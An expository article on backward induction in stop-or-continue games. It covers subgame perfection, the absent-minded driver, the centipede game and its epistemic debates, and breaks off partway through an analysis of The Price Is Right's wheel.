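# When backward induction solves stop-or-continue games, and when it fails

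## Game trees, Nash equilibrium and the backward-induction procedure

In a stop-or-continue game, the player at each turn either ends play or lets it continue. Examples include an auction in which bidders take turns raising or dropping out, and a business partnership that either partner can leave. Backward induction is the usual method for solving such games. The analyst starts at the last decision and works out what the player there would choose, then takes that choice as given to solve the decision before it, and repeats this step back to the first decision.

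A player choosing whether to stop or continue can often work out what to do by reasoning backward from the end of the game. If the game is finite and everyone sees every move, this method, called backward induction, always yields a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The proof is short, but it relies on several features of the game, any of which may be missing.

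### Trees and strategies

Game theorists draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. Each point where a player must choose is a decision node, and the branches leaving it are the actions available to that player. A path that ends does so at a terminal node, where each player receives a payoff, a number that is higher when the outcome is better for that player. A final node is a decision node where every available action ends the game. The horizon is the greatest number of rounds the game can last. A game has perfect information if players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move, as in chess.

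Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, uses a market-entry game as his running example. A challenger decides whether to enter a market where an incumbent is the only firm. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can acquiesce, which gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1, or fight, which gives both 0.

A strategy is a plan that names an action at every decision node where the player might have to move, including nodes that the plan itself keeps play from reaching. The last part sounds like pedantry until one looks at a game with more rounds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction*, a set of lecture notes, has one that lasts up to three days (payoffs to Player 1 come first):

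- On day one Player 1 can leave the relationship, for payoffs of (1, 1), or stay.
- On day two Player 2 can leave, for (0, 4), or stay.
- On day three Player 1 can leave, for (3, 3), or stay, for (2, 5).

Suppose Player 1 plans to leave on day one. His strategy must still specify what he would do on day three. Player 2's choice on day two depends on what she expects him to do on day three, and he needs a view about her choice to judge whether leaving on day one is wise. Osborne suggests reading the unreached part of a strategy as the player's belief about what others would expect him to do if play got that far.

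A pure strategy specifies a definite action at each node. Players can also randomise, either by choosing at random among complete plans before play (a mixed strategy) or by making a fresh random choice at each decision point (a behavioural strategy). The difference rarely matters when players remember what they have done, but it matters a great deal for the forgetful driver discussed below.

A subgame is the part of a game that follows a given decision node, treated as a game in its own right. The whole game is also a subgame. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames the players never reach when they follow those strategies.

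### The procedure, and the equilibrium it leaves out

For a finite game of perfect information, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Find a final node.
2. Compare what the player who moves there would get from each action, and pick the action that gives that player the most.
3. Delete the branches below that node and write in their place the payoffs, for all players, of the action just picked. The node is now an end point of a shorter game.
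4. Repeat on the shorter game until only the starting node is left, and solve that too.
5. Collect all the picked actions, including those at nodes that play will not reach. Together they make up one strategy for each player.

Backward induction solves the market-entry game in two passes. At the only final node, the incumbent gets 1 from acquiescing and 0 from fighting, so the analyst picks "acquiesce" and replaces the node with the payoffs (2, 1). The challenger now gets 2 from entering and 1 from staying out, so the solution is that the challenger enters and the incumbent acquiesces.

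Backward induction solves the three-day game in three steps. On day three Player 1 prefers 3 to 2 and leaves, which gives each player 3. On day two Player 2 compares 4 from leaving with 3 from staying, and leaves. On day one Player 1 therefore compares 1 from leaving with 0 from staying, so he leaves and each player gets 1. Both players would get more from either day-three outcome. The lecture notes attribute this to a lack of commitment. If Player 1 could bind himself on day one to stay on day three, Player 2 would compare 5 with 4 and stay on day two, and Player 1 would get 2 instead of 1. A promise to stay would not help, because on day three he would still prefer 3 to 2.

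Comparing the market-entry solution with the full set of Nash equilibria requires checking four strategy combinations, because each firm has two pure strategies. The challenger's payoff is listed first.

| | Incumbent would acquiesce | Incumbent would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger enters | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Challenger stays out | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The top-left cell, where the challenger enters and the incumbent does not fight, is the backward-induction solution. It is a Nash equilibrium because the challenger's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would fall from 1 to 0 if it fought. The bottom-right cell, where the challenger stays out and the incumbent plans to fight, is also a Nash equilibrium. The challenger's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it entered, and the incumbent gets 2 under either plan because it never has to act. The other two cells are not equilibria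 because the challenger would do better by switching.

The second equilibrium rests on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. Planning to fight does not lower its payoff as long as the challenger stays out, but after entry, fighting yields 0 and acquiescing yields 1. Since "fight" is not the incumbent's best action in the subgame after entry, the pair of strategies is not subgame-perfect. Backward induction never selects this pair because step 2 requires the best action at that node, as if play had reached it. The method therefore finds an equilibrium, but finding every Nash equilibrium requires another approach, such as checking the table.

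Osborne gives a further reason, based on learning, to discard the second equilibrium. A challenger who always stays out never sees how the incumbent responds to entry, so it is hard to explain how it would have learned that the incumbent fights. If challengers occasionally enter, by mistake or as an experiment, they find an incumbent that does better by acquiescing. If the incumbent could commit itself to fighting before the challenger moved, the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would get 2. But that is a different game tree, with an extra move at the start, and the analyst has to draw it before solving it.

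Backward induction rules out empty threats and also some plans that are not threats. In *Backward Induction*, Kamiński (2017) gives the example of a man with a gun who asks a passer-by for $100 and can then shoot himself whether or not she pays. In one Nash equilibrium, she refuses and he plans to shoot himself only if she pays. This plan is not a threat, because it discourages the payment he wants. It can be part of a Nash equilibrium only because she does not pay, so he never has to carry it out.

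### Why the result is a Nash equilibrium

By the theorem, every finite game of perfect information has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, and backward induction finds one. Since the whole game is one of its own subgames, this is also a Nash equilibrium. The MIT notes caution against assuming that best choices at every node automatically make a best plan. At each node, the procedure takes the player's own later moves as given and optimizes only the current move. A player who deviates may change many moves at once, so the proof must show that no combination of changes would raise that player's payoff.

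Suppose one player, Ann, considers any plan other than the strategy backward induction picked for her, while everyone else keeps to the strategies it picked for them. We want to turn her plan into her picked strategy one node at a time, without ever lowering her payoff.

First, we find a node where the two plans differ but after which they agree at all of Ann's nodes. We start from any disagreement and, as long as there is another further down the same path, move to that one. The tree is finite, so this search must stop at such a node.

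Next, we change her alternative plan only at that node, so that it takes the picked action there. Everyone, including Ann, now follows the picked strategies from this node onward. The procedure picked that action because it was best for Ann given this same continuation, so the change cannot lower her payoff if play reaches the node, and it has no effect otherwise.

Ann's plan now disagrees with the picked strategy at one node fewer. Repeating this step finitely many times removes every disagreement without lowering her payoff, so her original plan was no better than the picked strategy. The argument holds for any player and any alternative plan, so nobody gains by deviating alone. The same reasoning, started at any later node, shows that the strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in that subgame.

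In the three-day game, suppose Player 1 considers staying on both of his days. Player 2 leaves on day two, so Player 1 gets 0. If Player 1 first changes his day-three action to leaving, his payoff is still 0, because play never reaches day three. If he then changes his day-one action to leaving, his payoff rises to 1.

The proof leans on the structure of the game in three places.

**Backward induction needs a final node.** The procedure starts there, and the proof relies on a last point at which two strategies differ. With an infinite horizon, there may be neither. In an example from the MIT notes, a person chooses "good" or "bad" every day forever and gets 1 if every choice is good and 0 otherwise. If she plans to choose "bad" every day, changing any single day gains her nothing, yet the plan gives her the lowest possible payoff.

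**A best action at every node.** Step 2 assumes that there is a highest payoff to pick. There always is with finitely many actions, but there may not be with infinitely many. In Osborne's example, a single player names any number less than 1 and receives that number. She could always have named a larger one, so the game has no equilibrium, even though it lasts only one move. Backward induction can still work with infinitely many actions. In the notes' model of two firms that choose output one after the other, each firm can pick any quantity, but the procedure works because each has a best quantity.

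The proof changes Ann's plan at only one node, so she can follow the changed plan only if she can tell that node apart from her others. Perfect information guarantees that she can. It also guarantees that players move one at a time. When several players move at once, analysts use generalised backward induction, which replaces each stage with the payoffs of one of its Nash equilibria.

The theorem is about which strategies are in equilibrium, so its proof does not mention what the players believe about one another. Using backward induction to predict what people will do requires assuming a good deal more. The MIT notes state the assumption as common knowledge that every player will act rationally at every future node, even at nodes that rational play would never reach. One can fully accept the theorem and still doubt this assumption. In the three-day game, it requires Player 1 to expect that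 Player 2 will be rational on day two. He must also expect that, if he stayed on day one, she would still count on him to be rational on day three.

The theorem is also of little practical help in a very large game. If we model chess as a finite game, with a draw declared after enough repetition, the theorem implies that either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. It doesn't show which, and the game tree is far too big for anybody to work through to find out.

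### Ties

When two actions give the mover the same highest payoff, step 2 does not settle which one to pick, and the choice can greatly affect everyone who moved earlier. Osborne shows this in the market-entry game by raising the incumbent's payoff from fighting from 0 to 1 and leaving the challenger's payoffs unchanged. The incumbent is then indifferent between fighting and acquiescing after entry. If the analyst picks "acquiesce", the challenger enters, because it gets 2 from entering and 1 from staying out. If the analyst picks "fight", the challenger stays out, because entering would give it 0. Both solutions are subgame-perfect. The incumbent's threat to fight was empty under the original payoffs, but the incumbent now loses nothing by carrying it out.

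To find all the solutions, the analyst has to carry every combination of tied choices back up the tree separately. One of Osborne's examples has only two rounds of moves but six solutions, in which the first mover's payoff ranges from 1 to 3. If randomising is allowed, there may be infinitely many. If the indifferent incumbent acquiesces with probability q, entering is worth 2q to the challenger and staying out is worth 1. The challenger therefore enters when q is above one half, stays out when q is below it, and may do either when q is exactly one half, so every value of q belongs to some solution.

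Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, gives a rule for finding which outcomes survive in pure strategies. Each action open to the mover has a worst case, which is the worst outcome for the mover among those that backward induction allows after that action. The best of these worst cases sets a threshold, and an outcome survives if it gives the mover at least that much. In the modified entry game, staying out gives the challenger 1, while entering gives either 2 or 0. The worst cases are therefore 1 and 0, so the threshold is 1. "Stay out" survives with a payoff of 1 and "enter, acquiesce" survives with 2. "Enter, fight" drops out because a challenger that expected a fight would stay out.

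The solution is unique when there are no ties at any step, but here more than one outcome survives, and the challenger has to decide which to plan for. One of Seven's refinements has each mover guard against the worst that later movers might do while following the same rule, which here means staying out. Osborne, by contrast, suggests that a challenger who has met hundreds of incumbents, all of whom acquiesced, can reasonably enter. Both answers depend on something that is not in the tree, a preference for caution in the first case and a record of past play in the second.

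### The absent-minded driver

The third structural condition is that the player knows which node he is at. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a problem in which only this condition fails. A man sits in a bar and plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he is at one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

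The game has one player and two decision nodes, and the best action at the final node is clear. A driver who knew where he was could easily solve it by backward induction. At the second exit, he would turn off because that pays 4 and driving on pays 1. At the first exit, turning off pays 0, so he would drive on to get the 4 at the second.

The absent-minded driver cannot follow that plan because he cannot tell the two intersections apart. Game theorists put such nodes into a single information set, and a strategy assigns one rule to the whole set. His pure strategies are therefore "always exit", worth 0, and "always continue", worth 1. Backward induction starts by choosing "exit", the best action at the final node, but a driver who adopts that as his rule turns off at the first exit and gets 0.

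The driver can do better than either pure plan by tossing a fresh coin at each intersection to decide whether to turn off. Half the time he turns off at the first exit, a quarter of the time he gets home and a quarter of the time he reaches the motel, for an average of 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 1.25. Tossing a single coin in the bar to choose between the two pure plans gives him an average of only one half. No mixed strategy can beat the better of the two plans it mixes.

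A fair coin is not the best device, though. Suppose he continues with probability p at each intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, which has probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The most he can get is therefore 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, while a driver who knew where he was would get 4. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to a 1957 paper by Isbell, also prove that such randomising can be strictly better than every pure plan for a lone decision maker only if he is absent-minded. A player who has forgotten earlier facts but never meets the same information set twice in one run of play always has a pure plan that does at least as well as randomising.

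Piccione and Rubinstein also argued that the driver faces a paradox once he is on the road. Suppose he has settled on p = 2/3. Every trip brings him to the first intersection, and two trips in three bring him to the second, so when he finds himself at an intersection he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. If he now picks a new p to apply from this point on, the best value is 1/3. He wants to change his plan even though his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing unexpected.

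Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. The answer depends largely on what the driver can change at an intersection. The calculation that gave 1/3 lets him reset his behaviour here and at any intersection still to come. Alternatively, he might control only the action he is about to take and assume that he will follow p = 2/3 wherever else he has to choose. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium test of this sort, which weights each intersection by the chance of reaching it. Exiting scores 1 × 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. Continuing scores 2 from the first intersection (a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1) plus 2/3 × 1 from the second, which is also 8/3. The two actions tie, so he has no reason to abandon the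 plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves shown that the conflict disappears if one treats the driver as a team of separate selves. The dispute is therefore about how to describe his choice on the road and does not affect the calculation in the bar.

That calculation was easy because it only required maximising a quadratic in one unknown. Tewolde and colleagues explain that finding the best strategy for a forgetful player generally means maximising a polynomial in many probabilities, which is NP-hard. No known method stays fast on every such problem as it grows. In their experiments, a leading commercial solver finished only on tiny cases. Backward induction, by contrast, solves each node just once when there are no ties.

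### Where the method came from

Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess and found that it did not use backward induction, although many textbooks credit the method to it. Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without appealing to vague ideas such as a perfect player, and to find out how many moves a player in such a position needs to force the win. He argued that the player never needs more moves than there are possible positions. If a win took longer, some position would have to occur twice, and the winner could have played at its first occurrence as he did at the second and saved the moves in between. Zermelo set no rule to stop a game from going on forever, so his version of chess had no guaranteed last move from which to reason back.

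Dénes Kőnig pointed out in 1927 that the argument had a gap, since the opponent might not reply in the same way at the earlier occurrence. László Kalmár closed the gap shortly afterwards, again without backward induction. Kalmár's result applies when a "position" includes everything that can affect future play, whereas the repetition rule in chess ignores the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Seven has now proved that a player who can force a win in chess can do so without repeating a position even under the rule's narrower definition, so the repetition rules do not affect who wins under perfect play.

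The first proof by backward induction, as far as Schwalbe and Walker could tell, is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* of 1944. Kamiński finds the reasoning already implicit in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a market with a leading firm, and describes von Neumann's formulation, for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as exceedingly complex. Harold Kuhn simplified it in 1953, and Osborne credits him with the theorem that every finite game of perfect information has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, though that term came later. In 1960 Thomas Schelling's work on credible and incredible threats showed the weakness of some Nash equilibria, and in 1965 Reinhard Selten formally defined subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules them out. In 1978 Selten published the chain-store paradox, an example in which backward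 induction gives an answer that is hard to believe. Robert Rosenthal's centipede game followed in 1981.

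## The centipede game, where the method works and the answer is disputed

Robert Rosenthal's centipede game meets every condition of the theorem in the previous section. It is finite, the players move one at a time and see every move, and no step produces a tie. Backward induction therefore gives a single solution, in which the first player ends the game at once. Game theorists accept the calculation but have argued since the 1980s about whether rational players must behave that way.

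Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, tells the game as a story about coins. Ann has two stacks in front of her, one of $2 and one of $1. She can take the larger stack, which leaves Bob the smaller one and ends the game, or she can pass both stacks to him. He then has the same choice. After each pass an umpire adds $2, first to the larger stack, next time to the smaller, and so on in alternation. In a version with four moves, these are the possible results:

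| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $2 | $1 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $1 | $4 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $4 | $3 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | $3 | $6 |
| Bob passes at move 4 | $6 | $5 |

The total grows with every pass, from $3 to $11, but whoever makes the last pass gets $1 less than they would have got by taking instead.

At move 4, Bob would get $6 by taking and $5 by passing, so he would take. At move 3, Ann would therefore get $4 by taking and $3 by passing, so she would take. At move 2, Bob would get $4 by taking and $3 by passing, so he would take. At move 1, Ann gets $2 by taking and would get $1 by passing, so she takes the $2 and Bob gets $1.

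The three-day relationship in the previous section had the same structure, but a longer game makes the answer look much stranger. With 100 moves and the same pattern of payoffs, the players would end up with $102 and $101 if they passed every time. Under backward induction, Ann still takes $2 at move 1. After only two passes, every remaining outcome gives both players more than they get when Ann takes the money at move 1. In a similar version that Kamiński describes, this takes four passes.

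### Every Nash equilibrium ends at the first move

Backward induction finds one Nash equilibrium and may miss others, as it did in the market-entry game. But the centipede game has no equilibrium more generous than the one the method finds, even if the players randomise.

In every Nash equilibrium, with or without randomising, Ann takes at move 1 with certainty. To see why, suppose she passes there with positive probability, and consider the longest run of play that has positive probability. The game is certain to end right after the last pass in that run, so the player who makes that pass gets $1 less than he or she would have got by taking. That player could keep the same strategy but always take at that move. This would gain $1 whenever the player would otherwise have passed there, and make no difference in other cases. The player would therefore gain by deviating alone, which cannot happen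 in a Nash equilibrium.

This proof involves only moves that play might actually reach, and doesn't work backward from the end of the game. It uses the finite horizon once, to guarantee that there is a longest run. In centipede games with infinitely many players, which a later section covers, there may be no longest run.

Although all the equilibria lead to the same outcome, they can prescribe different actions at moves that play never reaches. Ann has two decisions and so four complete plans, but two of these take at move 1 and differ only in what she would do at move 3. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, merge such plans into one "reduced strategy". Doing the same for Bob leaves three strategies each (Ann's payoff is first):

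| | Bob takes at move 2 | Bob passes, then takes at move 4 | Bob always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Ann passes, then takes at move 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Ann always passes | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 6, 5 |

The top-left cell is the only pure-strategy equilibrium. It combines four equilibria from the unmerged table, because Ann could plan either action at move 3 and Bob could plan either at move 4. Neither plan affects payoffs if Ann takes at move 1. Of the four, only the one in which both players plan to take at every move is subgame-perfect.

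Bob's plan for move 2 does matter, even though he never carries it out, because it is what keeps Ann from passing. Suppose he would pass at move 2 with probability q and take at move 4. If Ann passes and then takes at move 3, she expects

1 × (1 − q) + 4q = 1 + 3q,

and this exceeds the $2 she can have now only if q is above one third. Every q from zero to one third therefore belongs to a Nash equilibrium. If Bob would also pass at move 4, the limit is tighter. Ann could then pass twice and expect (1 − q) + 6q = 1 + 5q, so q can be at most one fifth. There are infinitely many equilibria of this kind, and in all of them Ann takes $2 at the first move.

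### What Aumann proved

The result about Nash equilibria follows from the payoffs alone, but it does not show how people will play. In laboratory experiments, they usually pass for a while, as the next section describes. Predicting that rational players will take at once requires further assumptions about what they know or believe.

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, gave one set of assumptions strong enough. In the model, which Apt and Simon set out in full, each possible state of the world fixes a complete strategy for every player. Before play starts, each player knows their own strategy but may be unable to tell some states apart. A player knows a fact if it holds in every state they cannot rule out. The true state is always one of these, so nobody can know something false.

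In this model, a player is rational if, at each of their decision nodes, there is no other strategy that they know would give them a higher payoff from that node on. This applies even to nodes that the player knows will never be reached. Rationality is common knowledge if everyone knows that all the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end.

The theorem covers finite games of perfect information in which the player about to move never has the same payoff at two end points that can still be reached. If rationality is common knowledge at the start of such a game, the players' strategies are the ones backward induction selects.

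The proof for the four-move game starts at move 4, where Bob gets 6 from taking and 5 from passing, so if he is rational he plans to take, whatever Ann has planned. Ann knows that he is rational, so she knows that passing at move 3 would get her 3, and she plans to take at that move and get 4. Bob knows this and therefore plans to take at move 2. Ann knows that, so she takes at move 1. This last step requires her to know that Bob knows that she knows that he is rational. Each additional move would require another layer of knowledge, and common knowledge of rationality includes every layer.

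The assumption that rationality is common knowledge is consistent. Apt and Simon give a single-state model in which it holds, and in which everyone follows the backward-induction strategies and knows that everyone does. But the assumption is also very demanding. In a passage that Brandenburger quotes, Aumann himself called it an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice, using "ideal" as in "ideal gas".

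### What Bob should think if Ann passes

Ken Binmore in 1987, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden in 1989, and Philip Reny in 1992 all raised versions of the same objection. Suppose Ann passes at move 1. If rationality had been common knowledge, she would have taken, so Bob learns that something he was supposed to know is false. But the argument for taking at move 2 relied on that knowledge. Bob was to take because he was sure Ann would take at move 3, and he was sure of that because he was sure that she was rational and what she believed about his rationality.

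Pacuit and Roy, in a set of lecture slides, list the explanations open to Bob. Ann may have made a mistake. Or she may have passed on purpose, because she doubts that he is rational or has a different idea of what he expects from her. Rationality is not common knowledge in either case, but the explanations can lead him to different choices. If he puts the pass down to a slip of the hand, he will expect her to take at move 3, and he should take now. If he decides that she is the sort of person who passes, he may do better to pass too. Passing gets him 3 if she takes at move 3 and 6 if she passes again, so when he thinks she will pass again with probability x, he expects

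3 × (1 − x) + 6x = 3 + 3x.

This beats the 4 he can take now if x is above one third, so Bob can have reason to pass without believing that Ann is a habitual passer. Ann can work this out too, and if she thinks the chance that he will pass in response is above one third, she should pass at move 1, as shown above. Kamiński describes the same reasoning and notes that no explanation along these lines has won general acceptance.

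In a later paper, *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore explains why he thinks this matters even if Ann never passes. A rational player stays on the equilibrium path because of what she thinks would happen if she left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they decide how to respond. Binmore therefore thinks a model of rational players must also allow for irrational behaviour, because otherwise it leaves out what keeps Ann from passing.

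The objection shows that the case for taking needs a further premise, that a pass at move 1 would not change what Bob expects at move 3, but it does not establish that he should pass. Balkenborg and Winter (1994) make this clear in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, which looks for the weakest condition on rationality that is enough for backward induction in Aumann's framework. Each player must know that the players are rational at later nodes, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob could meet this condition even if he thinks Ann has just blundered. It seems to me an odd requirement of rationality, though, since people who have just done something foolish are often more likely to do it again.

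### Two readings of "if play reached this node"

Robert Stalnaker modeled the objection formally by adding belief revision, a rule for how players would change their beliefs after an event they had thought impossible. Aumann had a theorem that players reach the backward-induction outcome if it is common knowledge that they are all rational at every node. Stalnaker proved that this common knowledge does not guarantee that outcome. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2003) shows that both results are correct, because the two men meant different things by what a player would do "if" play reached a node.

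The difference is easiest to see in a game where the players want the same thing. Ann can stop, for payoffs of (2, 2), or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, for (1, 1), or continue. If he continues, Ann can stop, for (0, 0), or continue, for (3, 3). In the backward induction solution, both players continue at every turn.

Suppose instead that Ann plans to stop at once, though she would continue if she had a second turn. Bob plans to stop if he gets a turn, because he would take her unexpected move as a sign that she acts erratically and might well stop next, leaving him with 0. Both players know each other's plans. Ann is right to stop, since continuing would get her 1, and Bob's plan makes sense given what he would then believe about Ann. Stalnaker counts both players as rational at every node, yet the game ends at (2, 2).

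Aumann would call Bob's plan irrational because Bob knows at the start that Ann would continue on a second turn, and Aumann holds this knowledge fixed when he assesses what Bob would do. According to Apt and Simon's explanation of Halpern's account, Stalnaker instead asks whether Bob is rational in the nearest state where play does reach him, given what he would know there.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, called the objection unsound, but he also showed that the argument for the centipede game does not need the disputed "if". He assumed only common knowledge, at the start, that the players will choose rationally at the moves that play actually reaches. His proof resembles the one above for Nash equilibria. Suppose that move 3 is the latest move that play reaches in any state where this is common knowledge. In a state where play reaches move 3, Bob passed at move 2 although he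 knew that play would go no further than move 3. He knew that he was giving up 4 for 3, which contradicts the assumption that he chose rationally. The same reasoning rules out every move except the first.

This only works if we judge players by what they know when they choose. Aumann shows why with a three-move game. If Ann passes at move 3, play ends with $3 for her and $6 for Bob. Suppose Ann plans to pass at move 1 and take at move 3. Before play, Bob cannot tell this state from another in which she takes at once but would have passed at move 3. In that other state, passing at move 2 would get him $6 rather than $4. So at the start he does not know that any other plan is better than passing, and both players pass. But once Ann has passed, he knows he is in the first state, where passing costs him $1.

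The 1998 result gives Ann no reason to expect that Bob would take. If she thought the chance that he would pass was above one third, it would be rational for her to pass, and the result then implies that rationality was not common knowledge to begin with. Binmore criticizes arguments of this type for concluding that Ann will take without referring to her beliefs about what Bob would do.

### When players can be wrong about each other

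Aumann warned that his result requires knowledge in the strict sense. Assigning probability 1 to something is not enough, because a person can be certain of something false.

Brandenburger shows how much difference this makes in the same three-move game. Ann passes, planning to take $4 at move 3. She is sure Bob will pass because she thinks he gives her an even chance of passing again, in which case he would expect (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 from passing and 4 from taking. But Bob actually expects her to take at move 3, so he takes at move 2. Both players are rational, and each believes the other is. They depart from common belief in rationality only because Ann thinks Bob doubts her rationality.

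Players can depart from backward induction even without that doubt. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will take at once. If she passed, he would conclude that she was likely to pass again, so he plans to pass too. Ann has guessed his plan, so she passes, intending to take $4 at move 3. Before play, each is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Bob is wrong only about which rational plan Ann has adopted. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, proved more generally that common certainty of rationality at the start allows outcomes other than the backward-induction one.

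If players judge only whole plans, before play begins, the assumption rules out even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives the standard result that rational players who share a common belief in rationality will choose strategies that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. A strategy is strictly dominated if it does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. In the four-move game, this deletes nothing. Each of Ann's three reduced strategies is her best reply to one of Bob's, and all of Bob's give him $1 if she takes at once, so no strategy is strictly dominated. Every cell of the table above is therefore compatible with common belief in rationality, including the one where both players always pass.

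Binmore concluded that formal work had added little, because theorists usually doubted whether a model was the right one rather than whether someone had analysed it correctly. In the three-move game, he prefers the equilibrium in which Bob would pass with probability one third. Ann takes in this equilibrium, but passing would be just as rational because she expects $2 either way. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality gives no reason to reject this equilibrium. He later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably.

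Aumann's and Ben-Porath's theorems are compatible because Aumann's applies to players who cannot be mistaken about each other, and Ben-Porath's applies to players who can. Real players can be mistaken, so predicting that they will take at once requires evidence of how they would interpret a pass, which the game tree doesn't provide.

### Tying a player's moves together

Seven leaves the tree alone and changes what counts as a deviation. In what he calls a simple Nash equilibrium, each player picks a single probability of passing and has to use it at every turn. In the three-move game, Ann can still take at once in such an equilibrium, but there is also one in which both players always pass. Ann would like to pass at move 1 and take at move 3. But if she lowers her probability of passing, she also becomes more likely to take just $2 at move 1. Against a Bob who always passes, a passing probability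 of p gets her

2(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + 3p² = 2 + 2p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1, where she gets 3.

This does not conflict with the proof that every Nash equilibrium ends at the first move, because in that proof a player can change one move and leave the rest alone. Seven's restriction may suit people who follow a habit or a rule of thumb. A player who can treat the last move differently from the first will take at the last move and gain $1.

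Seven's other concept, historical equilibrium, links the moves of different players. Each player chooses a plan and how strongly to tie together the actions at successive moves, so a pass by Bob can make a further pass by Ann more likely. His example is a three-move game in which Ann gets 2 by taking at once. With Ann's payoff listed first, taking at move 2 gives (0, 3), taking at move 3 gives (4, 1), and passing throughout gives (3, 5). In one equilibrium Ann takes at once. In another she passes, Bob passes with probability 16/21, and if he does, Ann passes again half the time. The expected payoffs are then 8/3 for Ann and 3 for Bob.

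The passing equilibrium depends on how strong a link the model permits. Seven caps the link's strength at 4, so passing is an equilibrium only if 4 times Ann's payoff from the final pass exceeds her payoff from taking at that move. The example meets this condition because 12 exceeds 4. In a version with larger stakes, Ann would get 200 by taking at move 3 and 40 by passing. Four times 40 is 160, so she takes at move 1, even though passing throughout would produce the largest total. She also takes at move 1 in any centipede game where the total is fixed and backward induction strictly favours taking at every move, because one player can then gain only what the other loses.

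## The wheel on The Price Is Right, and how people play solvable games

Some of the best evidence on how people play games solvable by backward induction comes from the Showcase Showdown, a segment of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants play for prizes worth thousands of dollars. Nobody disputes the game's backward-induction solution, but it is hard to work out on the spot.

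Three contestants take turns at a wheel that shows every multiple of 5 from 5 to 100 cents, and everyone sees all the earlier spins. Each contestant spins once, then either stops or spins again and adds the two numbers. A total above 100 eliminates the contestant. The contestant with the highest remaining total wins a place in the show's final, where the prize is a "showcase" of goods such as cars and trips. Contestants who tie for the lead each spin once more, and the one with the highest number wins. A score of exactly 100 also earns a cash bonus.

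### Averaging over the wheel

The tree for this game contains chance moves, which are points where a spin of the wheel determines what happens next. Backward induction replaces each chance move with the average of the payoffs that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. The rest of the procedure and the proof stay the same, with expected payoffs in place of guaranteed ones.

The analysis is simplest if we first leave out the bonuses, so that each contestant only wants to maximise her chance of winning. The last contestant wins if her first spin beats the best earlier score and must spin again if it falls short, so she has a decision to make only if she ties. If she ties with one rival at a score of s and stops, she wins the spin-off half the time. If she spins again, she wins unless the spin takes her over 100, so her chance of winning is 1 − s/100. At 50 the two options are equally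 good. At 55 spinning wins only 45% of the time, so she should stop. If she ties with both rivals, stopping wins a third of the time. Spinning wins 35% of the time at 65 and 30% at 70, so she should spin at 65 and stop at 70.

The second contestant can now work out her chance of winning with a given score. Suppose her first spin is 55, which puts her ahead of the first contestant, and she stops.

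- The last contestant beats 55 with her first spin 45% of the time.
- She ties 5% of the time and then wins half of the spin-offs, which adds 2.5%.
- She lands below 55 the other 50% of the time and spins again. Nine of the 20 numbers then take her past 55 without exceeding 100, and one produces a tie. She therefore wins 45% + 2.5% = 47.5% of these cases, which adds 23.75%.

The last contestant wins 71.25% of the time in total, which leaves the second contestant with 28.75%. The same count for any score of 50 or more gives her a winning chance of

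(2k² − 3k + 21)/800,

where k is the score divided by 5. To find the value of spinning again from 55, she averages this expression over the nine numbers that keep her at 100 or below, and counts zero for the 11 that eliminate her. The average is 28.03%, so stopping is very slightly better.

The first contestant has to survive both rivals. If she stops at 65, there are 400 equally likely pairs of numbers for the second contestant's two possible spins, and in 157 of them the second contestant neither beats nor ties her. The last contestant then fails to overtake her 40% of the time. That gives 15.7%, and ties add another 0.6%. Doing this for every score and averaging over the second spin produces these chances of winning:

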